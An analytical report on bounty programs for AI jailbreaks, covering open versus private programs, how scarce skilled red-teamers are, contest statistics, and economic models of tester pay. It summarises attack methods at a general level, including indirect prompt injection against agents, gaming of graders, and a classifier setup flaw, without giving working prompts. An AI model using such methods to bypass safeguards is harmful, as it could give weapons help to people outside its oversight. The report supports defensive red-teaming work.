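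The company illustrates this last rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity on this scale therefore depends on what other tools attackers have at the time of the assessment.

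Publishing the scale lets a tester estimate how Anthropic will rate her finding before she submits it. The company may raise the calculated level, for example when a fix isn't possible soon, but it may not lower it. Anthropic still has discretion over the rating, because it assigns the four scores that produce the level. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale, but it only partly addresses their complaint until someone independent applies it.

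Anthropic's biology bounty reverses these terms. It offers pay but requires an application and an NDA, and it keeps the grading rubric private, so comparing the two programs would not show whether testers care more about money or about freedom to publish. Neither program covers jailbreaks for chemical weapons, since the closed one now seeks biological information and the open one covers cyber attacks.

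### Leaks, volume and Google's objection

An open program invites more people to look for dangerous methods, and some of them may leak what they find. Hjalmar Wijk, who then worked at ARC Evals, an organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities, raised this worry with Rethink Priorities in 2023. Alex Rice of HackerOne replied that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably find the same methods anyway, so a bounty made it more likely that someone honest would find them first. He also thought people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, since criminal groups train their own members. HackerOne earns money from bounties, but his point about training has some support. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

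Rice's argument works best if the developer can fix a weakness soon after learning of it. If a bounty turns up weaknesses faster than the company fixes them, it could leave more people knowing how to exploit them. But a closed program also risks leaks, because someone who has found a jailbreak but can't report it, or won't sign an NDA, may post it on social media. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

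An NDA of the proposed kind would be hard to write, because even a general description of a jailbreak can reveal too much. If a company has blocked one prompt but not similar ones, a description of the method can help other people find those that still work. When a jailbreak works on five companies' models, a researcher who publishes as soon as one company has fixed it exposes the other four. The clearing house could wait for the slowest company, but then that company could delay publication indefinitely. A fixed deadline prevents this, but it means that some jailbreaks will occasionally be published too early. That risk is tolerable for many software flaws, but much less so for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons.

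A more ordinary problem is the volume of submissions. Rethink Priorities estimated that traditional bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money. If the same ratio held for jailbreaks, a public prize of $50,000 would attract about a thousand people. OpenAI's 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which asked the public for problematic outputs, drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes, each worth only $500 in credit for using OpenAI's models. One researcher felt that OpenAI's staff had learned nothing of real value from the entries, although some added examples of problems the staff already knew about.

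The same researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and suggested that future entrants submit several examples of the same underlying problem. This would discourage people who had seen a single odd answer and give the developer more to work with. Anthropic's rule that a jailbreak with no benefit to attackers scores zero could also help reviewers dismiss weak reports early. But an expert still has to review any report that looks serious, and an open program will probably receive more of these reports too.

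Google has a more basic objection. Piao and colleagues quote policy language in which it told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Google has also said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. OpenAI once argued similarly that such problems were not standalone flaws it could fix directly, but it now pays for universal biology jailbreaks.

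Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried Google's buttons for reporting answers. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. A separate legal form comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

Google is right that no disclosure program will end jailbreaking, but developers can still make attacks much harder. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's experts have needed more and more time to find universal jailbreaks. A detailed report of a jailbreak can help developers strengthen their safeguards. The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session applies when a chatbot swears at the person who provoked it, but not when it helps that person build a weapon, because the victims would be people who never used the product.

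### Two-tier programs

The UK agencies' hybrid of open and private programs would admit everyone but give trusted testers extra access. The public tier would bring in unfamiliar people and ideas. The trusted tier would cover work that a developer can't safely open to everyone, such as testing a model with some of its safeguards switched off.

Rethink Priorities proposed the parts of a two-tier system in 2023. It recommended public contests on released models, some run by developers and others by independent organisations. It also recommended private tests for people who had proved themselves, who might come from the bounty community that the contests helped to create. These trusted testers could receive unpublished information about a model's training, examine its internal activity while it produced an answer, or fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. The US Department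 of Defense's "Hack the Pentagon" bounty had similarly given vetted researchers access to internal servers.

Rethink Priorities suggested rewards of up to $100,000 for the private tests. For some public contests, it suggested as much as $1 million if an entrant showed that an AI had a dangerous ability that the developer's existing testers had missed. Trusted testers would get better access but not always better pay, so an unknown person with an exceptional finding could still earn the largest prize. The organisation expected bounties to become riskier and less useful for finding talent as AI became more capable, so it advised organisers to review every year how much access was still safe.

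Parsons's idea of using a narrow public program to recruit for private ones is more practical for a company starting now, because the narrow scope limits the risk. A developer might, for instance, invite the public to attack one safeguard using harmless questions, then invite the best entrants to test its biology safeguards. Checking entrants' identities would give the organiser some protection without requiring newcomers to have a track record.

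A narrow scope removes some of the variety that made openness attractive, and it determines which skills the organiser sees. A contest in fooling a chatbot with clever wording will find people who are good at that, but they may not be good at judging whether an answer about pathogens is accurate or at attacking an agent through a web page. The public task needs to resemble the private work closely enough to predict success in it, without exposing the sensitive part.

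The organiser must also explain how people move up to the trusted tier. With a published standard, such as two valid bypasses in a year, newcomers know what to aim for. If staff invite people they like, the trusted tier has the same blind spots as any private program, even though the developer is also paying to run a public one.

A well-run two-tier program could answer most of the arguments about supply without resolving Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints about accountability. The developer could promote its best public testers, put them under a permanent NDA and continue to grade their findings in secret. Rethink Priorities similarly warned in 2023 that bounties might draw people away from publishing examples of AI failures and into submitting them privately. It recommended that organisers publish submissions by default and explain publicly why they withheld any dangerous ones. A developer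 could apply that rule to both tiers, although in biology it would have to withhold much of the detail.

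## How scarce the skills are

Private programs and the trusted tier of a two-tier program compete for people who have already proved themselves, so the number of such people matters. "Scarce" can mean four things. It could mean that few people have ever tried to get past an AI system's safeguards, or that many have tried but few can succeed against a current system. It could also mean that those who can succeed are unwilling to take part, because they dislike the terms or have better-paid work, or that they are willing but have only a few free hours a week.

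A developer needs to know why testers are scarce. An open contest helps if few people have tried testing, and training helps if few have the skills. Better pay or a narrower NDA attracts people who can already do the work. If testers have too little time, a developer may do better to hire three full-time than to add three hundred people to a mailing list.

The largest published figures are for people who have tried red-teaming, or at least signed up. Fredrikson told Kahn that the Arena's community grew to about 15,000, measured by participation in its channel on Discord, a chat service. *Research-First AI Security*, a page on Gray Swan's website, puts the number of red-teamers at over 23,000. The higher figure may include everyone who ever opened an account, and the lower one may include people who only chat. Neither figure shows how many of these people could get past a well-defended model.

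The number of accepted testers can also overstate how many are testing. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. Most said they had attacked language models before, but some never became active. In a January 2026 paper on a newer version, Anthropic counted a user's queries as testing only if the classifiers had refused more than 5% of them. It thought some of the other users might be using the program for something else.

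### The parts of the skill

A tester has to devise an attack, judge whether the output is dangerous, and write a report that lets others reproduce the attack. If the target is an agent, she may also have to build an environment to test it in. People learn these skills at very different speeds, and an organiser can sometimes supply a skill that a tester lacks.

Many people can apply published attacks, and the skill is quickly learned. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest in which 72 people, roughly a third of the players, solved all 11 challenges. The players used known techniques well but were less prepared for defences that had several steps and depended on context. Far fewer people can invent a new attack on a well-defended system, and formal qualifications are a poor guide to who can do it. Gray Swan says some of its best testers started with no formal background.

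Setting up a test environment takes more conventional technical skill. The tester may need a working agent with access to an inbox, a shop or a collection of code, all simulated so that nobody gets hurt. Many programmers could build this, and one good environment can serve hundreds of testers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest with 41 such scenarios. Entrants used a web page and did not have to set up anything. The organisers have since released their software, so other researchers can use the same scenarios, but they have not released most of the attacks.

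Contest results slightly overstate entrants' skill, because entrants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly what action they had to get the agent to take. A real attacker would have to discover much of this first. Someone who did well in a contest may still be unable to prepare a test of a live product from scratch.

Judging whether an answer about biology is dangerous takes the longest to learn. AISI wrote more than 280 difficult open-ended questions in biology and as many in chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the best models now score higher. A specialist in one field of biology may therefore be unable to tell whether a model's answer about another field is correct. AISI had some model-written protocols checked in a real lab to see whether they were feasible, which few freelance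 testers could arrange.

An organiser needs fewer people to judge answers than to attack the safeguards. In its January 2026 paper, Anthropic describes using a language model to grade answers against rubrics. An answer counted as a success if it got at least half the score of one from a model without safeguards. An expert has to write and check the rubric, but the tester then doesn't need a biology degree. An organiser could also pair a good attacker with a biologist, since neither needs the other's skills.

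Writing a reproducible report is probably the easiest skill to teach, since it mostly takes the patience to repeat an attack and record how often it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. Even for the better-defended Claude and GPT models, the researchers put the success rate only at 50% or more.

Contests give people little practice at checking an attack before they report it. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, entrants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and only 13% passed. Some entrants may have misjudged their results, and others may have submitted attacks they were unsure of because there was no penalty for failing. A company that pays staff to check every report would want testers to be more selective.

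People who can do every part of a test alone are much rarer than people who can do one part. An organiser that provides the environment, the rubric and a report form mainly needs people who can devise new attacks.

### Fredrikson's account of the pool

Fredrikson's remarks in October 2026 about a shrinking pool and quickly trained undergraduates seem to support different conclusions about how scarce the skills are. He also told Kahn that the Arena's community had not fallen below 15,000, but that it "definitely would be shrinking" without a lot of work by Gray Swan to keep people engaged.

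These claims are about different groups. The 15,000 are people who have joined a community, while the shrinking pool is the people who can still beat the current targets and want to. In the first Arena contest, in 2024, clever testers could usually get past even the best-defended models within about a day, and the weakest within minutes. Developers have since strengthened their models and turned many of them into agents. As a hypothetical example, if 10% of the community could beat the best models in 2024 and 3% can now, the pool has shrunk from 1,500 people to 450 without anyone leaving the community.

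The remark about undergraduates concerns how quickly new people can join the pool. The pool could still be small if few people have put in the time, or if many lose interest before they become good. What Fredrikson calls "pretty competent" may also fall well short of what a biology bounty requires. He gave no figure for how many capable people there were then or are now.

Gray Swan has a commercial interest in both halves of Fredrikson's account. It sells the services of the Arena's top performers, which it advertises in *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*, but it also needs newcomers to keep joining the Arena, and they are more likely to join if they think they can learn. Fredrikson may still be right. His company has run more of these contests than almost anyone, and admitting that its community needs constant encouragement does little to help it sell its services.

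The turnout at Gray Swan's contests offers a rough check. Gray Swan reported 631 participants in the first one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives almost 2,000 for the contest of March and April 2025, in which AISI helped to judge attacks on agents. Dziemian and colleagues' later contest, also on agents, drew 464. Dividing the prize money and the attempts by the number of entrants gives these averages:

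| Contest | Entrants | Prize money | Prize money per entrant | Attempts per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 631 | $40,000 | $63 | about 160 |
| Spring 2025, agents | almost 2,000 | $171,800 | about $86 | about 900 |
| Later contest, agents | 464 | $40,000 | $86 | about 585 |

The first and last contests offered the same prize money, and the last drew 26% fewer people, which is what we would expect if Fredrikson is right. But the spring 2025 contest was also about agents, and it offered about four times as much money as the first and drew three times as many people. Prize money may affect turnout at least as much as technical difficulty does. The contests also differed in length, rules and probably publicity, so three of them aren't enough to show which matters more.

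The 464 entrants in the last agent contest made about 272,000 attempts, while the 631 in the first made 100,000. A smaller group can therefore do more work if the people who stay are the keen ones.

The contest Gray Swan launched in October 2026 will be a better test. It has $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios appear each week until 2 November. At the earlier rate of one entrant per $86 in prizes, it would attract about 3,500 people. A much lower turnout would support Fredrikson's claim that fewer people are able and willing, while a higher one would suggest that money can still attract them.

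### How contest entrants share the successes

Turnout is a poor measure of ability, because a few entrants usually account for much of the success. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, 8,648 attacks succeeded, an average of about 19 per entrant, but the researchers report that contributions were very unequal and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results.

They also looked for universal attacks, which here meant groups of successful attacks with almost the same wording that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five main groups. Four came from one person each, and nine people contributed to the fifth. A single entrant submitted all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

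So many groups had a single author partly because the search looked for similar wording, and people who reuse their own text produce similarly worded attacks. The search might have missed groups of people who had the same idea but phrased it differently. Still, one entrant found an approach that worked in half the scenarios, and a developer would want to hear from that person.

Some entrants can also succeed more often simply because they make more attempts. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so someone who tried ten times as often as an equally skilled rival could expect about ten times as many successes. To separate skill from persistence, organisers would need to publish each entrant's number of attempts and success rate against the same model.

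*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* reports a different pattern, in which a large group of players solved all 11 challenges and many others solved very few. It concludes that the talent pool is strong but that beginners need more help. The strength of the talent pool is hard to judge from this contest. If a third of players can finish every challenge, the challenges aren't hard enough to distinguish the best players from the merely good ones, or to show how many would succeed against a leading developer's model.

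Results against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, are more informative. Only 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts on it succeeded. That is about 60 successes, so at most about 60 people, or 13% of the entrants, beat it. The real number is probably much lower, because someone who finds a working attack tends to use it again. But only 130 to 160 people attacked a typical model, and some who never tried Opus 4.5 might have beaten it if they had.

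The researchers tried a sample of successful attacks on all the models. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5, while those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An organiser who ranks testers by their total number of successes could therefore pick people who are very good at beating weak models but not strong ones.

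The number of entrants who could have beaten a complete commercial system may be even lower than 60. The organisers wanted to test the model itself, so they asked vendors to turn off the filters and classifiers that normally surround it. A tester in Anthropic's biology bounty has to get past those too.

### Expert hours per jailbreak

AISI measures difficulty by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. The first took ten minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The second took more than seven hours, and the experts had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

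This change can create a shortage even if nobody leaves the field. A tester with seven free hours a week could have broken the first system about forty times in a week, but could expect at best one jailbreak a week against the second, even with the skill of AISI's staff.

Xander Davies of AISI calls hours a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. The comparison covers only two systems and one team. His team has spent two years on this work and keeps developing more sophisticated attacks, so its times may understate how much harder the task has become for everyone else. Hours also don't measure how many people outside AISI could succeed given enough time.

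The difficulty of jailbreaking varies widely, even among recent systems. Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biology but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defending particular models and subjects, and has found little connection with how capable the models are.

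Expert testers are scarce mainly where developers have invested most in defence. For other systems, someone who has read about existing attacks may be a good enough tester. AISI reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some of the recent systems it tested. The developers of those systems could learn a lot from beginners before they needed to compete for experts.

### Demand and pay

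Demand for the best testers may be smaller than talk of a shortage suggests. If six developers each released four models a year and wanted ten people to spend 40 hours each attacking every model, the work would take 9,600 hours a year. Ten people working a little over half-time could do all of it if every developer trusted them. If each tester had only 100 hours a year to spare, the same work would need 96 people. These numbers are invented, and developers might want far more testing, but the number of people needed depends heavily on whether testers do the work as a job or a hobby.

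Developers would still need more testers than the hours of work require, because if the same ten people tested the safeguards at all six companies, a weakness they overlooked would go unnoticed at every company.

Governments want some of the same people. AISI tests systems for most of the leading developers, and Davies said at the end of his talk that his team was hiring. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with Gray Swan, AISI and several developers to analyse the 464-person contest, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Governments can get data on attacks from contests without employing every attacker, but someone with the right skills still has to design the tests and interpret the results.

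Firms that use AI are a much larger group of potential customers. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 respondents in 105 countries, in which 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Most of these firms need to know whether a stranger's email can make their own agent leak a customer's details, rather than whether someone can find a universal biology jailbreak. A competent tester without exceptional talent could often find that out. But many firms may not pay for such a test, given how many AI vendors don't accept reports of jailbreaks.

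Parsons reports that Intigriti has seen a significant rise in customers who include AI systems in their programs, and that more of its researchers are developing AI security skills. He expects safeguard testing to become a standard skill among security researchers if the incentives are right. He gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the supply of testers is growing faster than demand.

Pay could help show how scarce these skills are, but the published amounts are mostly prizes. The spring 2025 contest paid less than ten cents per attempt on average. If an attempt took a minute, that would be under $6 an hour, though the winners did much better and many others earned nothing. People who accept those odds presumably enjoy the work, want to learn or hope it will lead to a job. They may stop if the work becomes harder and less fun, which could be why Gray Swan has to work to keep its community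 engaged.

Gray Swan (2025) reports that by June 2025, about a year after the Arena began, it had paid testers over $370,000 across its contests and hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among the participants. Those hires are a tiny fraction of the community, but the company can hire only as many people as it has work for, so their number doesn't measure how many participants were good enough to hire.

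Prize money and rewards have since grown. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, ran a $100,000 AI security contest from 31 August to 29 September 2026, three weeks before Gray Swan launched its $300,000 one. OpenAI's top biology reward has doubled, and Anthropic's has risen from $15,000 to $35,000 since 2024. These increases could be a sign that testers are scarce, or developers may simply be paying for a harder task, since each finding now takes more work. If a jailbreak that once took an afternoon now takes a month, a reward that has only doubled is a large cut in hourly pay, and perhaps not enough to keep the best testers interested.

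Salaries, vacancies and the time employers take to fill them would be better evidence than prizes, but none of these figures shows how many qualified testers there are. Developers could make a rough estimate by comparing their lists of people who have found serious bypasses. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If one developer lists 40 people, another lists 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimate is 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100.

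The true number would probably be higher than the estimate, because keen testers join several programs, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The lists would also leave out people who never apply and people every organiser rejects. To protect testers' privacy, the companies could give their lists to a third party that would publish only the total.

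## Whether private programs get enough qualified testers

A private program has enough testers if they are likely to find a serious bypass before an attacker does. That depends on the number of testers, how much work each one does, and the attackers they are up against. If twenty testers and five equally able attackers start looking for the same bypass on the same day, the testers have an 80% chance of finding it first. Testers have a better chance when the developer lets them start before release, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But if a system has several bypasses, an attacker may still find one that the testers haven't.

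A handful of testers would be enough to expose weak safeguards in some models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker could reliably jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks for under $300 each. It reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaking.

### The chance that somebody succeeds

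In an invented example, fifty vetted testers each have a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in a well-defended model. If they work independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If twenty of them refuse to sign the NDA, the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. An open program with two thousand independent entrants, each with a 0.1% chance, has an 86% chance of at least one success. Its chance is higher than that of all fifty vetted testers because it has forty times as many people, each a twentieth as likely to succeed.

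An organiser who wanted a 90% chance could recruit 114 testers with a 2% chance each, or keep the original fifty and raise each one's chance to about 4.5% with better access, advice or pay. If there aren't 114 such people to recruit, only the second option is available.

All three figures are too high, because testers who share methods tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has a weakness the common methods can reach. If it does, each vetted tester has a 4% chance of finding it, and if it doesn't, nobody finds anything. Each tester's overall chance is still 2%, but the combined chance falls from 64% to 44% for the fifty testers and from 45% to 35% for the thirty. For the open program, it falls from 86% to 49% when the entrants' chances are adjusted in the same way.

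The open program loses most because it relied on having many testers, and under these assumptions adding people cannot raise the chance above 50% unless someone brings a new method. An open program may well attract more people with new methods, in which case its maximum chance would be higher. But an organiser who counts two thousand entrants as two thousand separate chances will badly overestimate how thoroughly they have tested the model.

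### Anthropic's invited testers

The best documented private program is Anthropic's test of its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it ran in 2024 and described in a paper in early 2025. HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* announced the round in August 2024, with applications closing on 16 August. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. All but six of them came through the public announcement, so the company relied very little on testers it already knew.

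The application form asked about experience with jailbreaking and included open-ended questions. Anthropic used its Claude 3 Opus model to grade the answers from 1 to 5 on effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the people with the highest scores. They included academics, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers. Anthropic published the distribution of the scores but didn't compare them with how the testers later performed, so it's unclear whether the grading picked out the best applicants. About half of the applicants were admitted, so it can't have been very selective.

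Anthropic counted 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. More than half of the people it accepted therefore did little or nothing. Anthropic estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. It based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey, and acknowledges that people may overstate their hours. The central estimate works out to about 26 hours per active tester over two months.

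They submitted 113 reports, of which Anthropic analyzed 85 after removing those that were inapplicable, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission. None contained answers to all ten questions, even by the looser standard of half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained more than six answers by that standard. By the stricter standard of matching the unguarded model, the most successful tester got six answers across all her reports.

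Anthropic thinks the best reports mostly exploited its grading. Some testers reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got the model to produce very long answers that scored points because of their length. One report contained an apparent universal jailbreak that depended on a mistake in Anthropic's setup, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The report was still useful because an attacker could have used the same mistake.

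The testers may have found no universal jailbreak because the safeguards were strong or because the testers weren't good enough. This prototype was unusually hard to break because it was so strict. It would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude's website, far too much for a real product.

The number of hours spent testing sets a rough limit on how much such a result should reassure a developer. If these testers needed an average of 1,600 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and successes came at random, they would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Ten people working full-time for a month put in about 1,600 hours. The result is therefore good evidence that a lone amateur would fail, but much weaker evidence that a well-staffed, persistent group would.

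### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the company's classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later decided to also pay the other two people who passed.

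| | Invited round, 2024 | Public demonstration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active of 405 invited | 339 |
| Length | two months | one week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | about 26 | about 11 |
| Got answers to every question | none | four |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Paid per hour | about $20 | about $15 |

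The 339 participants probably don't include people who tried but never passed the first question, since 339 is also the number who passed it. Nobody passed all eight levels until the sixth day. A two-person team found the universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's method borderline because he had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question.

The public did better than the invited testers, but had an easier task. The demonstration appears to have used an updated system that Anthropic had tuned to refuse far fewer harmless questions, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the usual refusal rate. The demonstration covered one subject instead of four. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas most invited testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

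Chance could also explain part of the difference. If the two systems had been equally hard to break and universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate per hour, a single universal jailbreak would have had a 44% chance of turning up in the public demonstration, which accounted for 44% of the combined hours. One success against none is very weak evidence of which group had the better testers. Luck is a less likely explanation for four people passing every level, but the easier target and faster feedback could explain that.

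The speed of the public response is more impressive. Participants put in about 530 hours a day, compared with roughly 80 in the invited round. A developer with only a week before a release may get much more testing from an open call, if it can find questions safe enough to publish.

### Later private rounds

In its January 2026 paper, Anthropic compares four successive classifier systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The rate fell from 0.0187 for the oldest system to 0.0051 for the newest, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

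Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no universal jailbreak. The paper doesn't give the number of testers, so it's impossible to tell whether a few people did most of the work.

A rate based on one discovery is very uncertain. If the newest system had been no stronger than the oldest, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is probably real, but more testing would have made the evidence much stronger.

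The paper also contains the clearest evidence that a private bounty can miss something important. In one of the four systems, a classifier that used little compute read every conversation and passed the suspicious ones to a more capable classifier. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in this system that the bounty's testers had missed. So for at least one system, the private program either didn't have enough of the right people or didn't get enough work out of them.

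Anthropic got more from its existing testers through changes that cost little compared with finding another fifty experts. It gave them sample questions with the grading rubrics, which improved the quality of their reports. It replaced credits with direct access to the test system. It also moved reward money from partial successes towards universal jailbreaks, and added 5% to the reward for each especially detailed answer.

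OpenAI has announced the terms of its biology bounties since July 2025, but not how many people applied, how many took part or whether anyone won. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it doubled the top reward because too few people were taking part or because many were and none succeeded.

### A few invited testers or a large crowd

Economists have studied the same choice for software bugs. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, model a private program as a fixed number of invited people and a public program as a crowd that grows without limit. In both, the organiser announces a prize, and each person takes part only if her expected winnings exceed her own cost of searching, which includes her time and whatever she could earn elsewhere. If several people find the same bug, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize.

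If n people are invited, the chance that at least one of them finds a bug is 1 − (1 − qF)ⁿ, where q is the chance that any one searcher finds it and F is the probability that a person's costs are low enough for her to take part. This formula adjusts the earlier calculation to account for the people who decline the invitation.

In a very large crowd, the expected number of people who search levels off. Each extra searcher makes it less likely that any other will win, so people with higher costs drop out until only those with the lowest costs remain. If there is one bug and it certainly exists, the number of searchers, κ, settles where

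κ = v(1 − e^(−qκ)) / c

where v is the prize and c is the lowest cost anyone has. The chance that somebody finds the bug is then 1 − e^(−qκ).

For example, suppose a bounty pays $50,000, each searcher has a 2% chance of success, and people's search costs range evenly from $500 to $1,500. If the organiser invites fifty people, about 17 will search, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 29%. With an unlimited crowd, about 80 will search and the chance is 80%, because a large crowd includes many people whose costs are close to $500, while a random fifty includes only a few. Once the crowd is large, more registrations make no difference, so the organiser has to raise the prize to get more people searching.

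If the invited people are better at the work, and each has a 5% chance of success instead of 2%, about 35 of the fifty will search, because they expect to win more. The chance that at least one succeeds rises to 83%. In this example, a private program can match an unlimited crowd if its testers are about two and a half times as likely to succeed. An organiser who invites everyone who fills in a form well may not achieve that, but one who invites people with a record of success against strong models might.

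Gersbach and colleagues treat a researcher's giving up little to take part as a sign of high ability, since a skilled researcher needs less time. That is less convincing for jailbreaks. An open prize would attract a student with a free summer, who may have little skill, before a biosecurity expert, who may have to turn down other paid work.

The model also shows why enjoyment is so valuable to an organiser. If the people who mind the work least would search without pay, a large enough crowd is almost certain to find the bug whatever the prize. Gersbach and colleagues think this less plausible, because even able people have to make an effort to search and to report what they find. Yet many contestants in Gray Swan's arenas work for very little money, so at least some people seem to enjoy jailbreaking enough to accept that. The crowd's near-certain success also depends on each person having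 a real chance of finding the bug, so even a million people who can only copy old attacks would fail against an AI model that blocks all of those attacks.

A developer could use the same model to decide how many testers it wants. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak before release is worth $1 million to the developer, and that each person's search costs $500 and has a 2% chance of success. The developer should want about 184 searchers, since beyond that point another would add less than $500 in expected benefit. To attract that many from a large crowd, it would have to offer a prize of about $95,000. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the calculation shows why a company that fears a very costly misuse might sensibly pay far more than the current rewards.

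The paper's main proposal is to plant an artificial bug and offer a prize for finding it. Testers then know there is something to find, which encourages them to take part, and they may find a real bug while looking. One planted bug is enough to get the full benefit. Planting a bug helps most when the organiser would highly value finding a real one, when real bugs are likely to exist, or when the budget is small.

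A developer could do this for safeguards by leaving one known bypass unblocked on a test copy of the model. That would also make a failed search easier to interpret. Suppose the planted bypass had taken the developer's own experts a full day to find. The testers' failure to find any others would be reassuring if most of them found the planted one, but would mean very little if none of them did.

### What a tester can expect to earn

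If a tester has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak that pays $50,000, her expected return is $1,000. For 40 hours of work, that is $25 an hour, less than many skilled security researchers could earn from ordinary contract work. She also has a 98% chance of earning nothing for the week, unless the organiser pays for partial successes.

A tester can expect to earn less if only the first person to succeed gets paid, as in OpenAI's 2025 bounty for GPT-5. If fifty testers each have a 2% chance of succeeding, there is a 64% chance that somebody wins the $50,000. Each tester's expected winnings are then about $636, or $16 an hour. The prize would have to rise to almost $79,000 to bring that back to $25 an hour.

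These estimates are close to what Anthropic paid in 2024, when testers earned an average of about $20 an hour. Because the hours are uncertain, the true average could be between about $13 and $29. Anthropic's total included nearly $3,000 for answering the survey, at $50 a response. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but testers could earn partial rewards, which probably kept some of them working.

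There is little direct evidence of how much more testing higher rewards for safeguard bypasses would attract. In Anthropic's rounds, the top reward rose from $15,000 to $35,000, yet testers spent 4,720 hours on the first prototype and only 1,736 on the newest system. The rounds may have differed in length and in how many people Anthropic admitted, so the drop doesn't show that better pay discourages testers, but it does show that a higher maximum reward doesn't guarantee more hours.

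Work on conventional bug bounties suggests that what researchers find depends on their skills as well as on the money offered. Gersbach and colleagues cite an empirical study by Maillart and colleagues (2017) to support the view that each researcher's skills suit some bugs better than others. If jailbreaks are similar, paying the same fifty people twice as much may produce more attacks of the kinds they already know. Spending some of that money on people with different skills could uncover other kinds.

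A developer could also pay testers by the hour. Fifty testers working 40 hours each at $25 an hour would cost $50,000, whether or not they found anything. That would suit people who can't afford to lose a week's income if they find nothing or somebody else wins first. But it would attract people who log hours without trying very hard, so the developer would still want to offer a bonus for success.

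### OpenAI's higher rewards for software flaws

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced much larger rewards for conventional software vulnerabilities reported to its security program, which is separate from its biology bounty and its Safety Bug Bounty. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the developer platform can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

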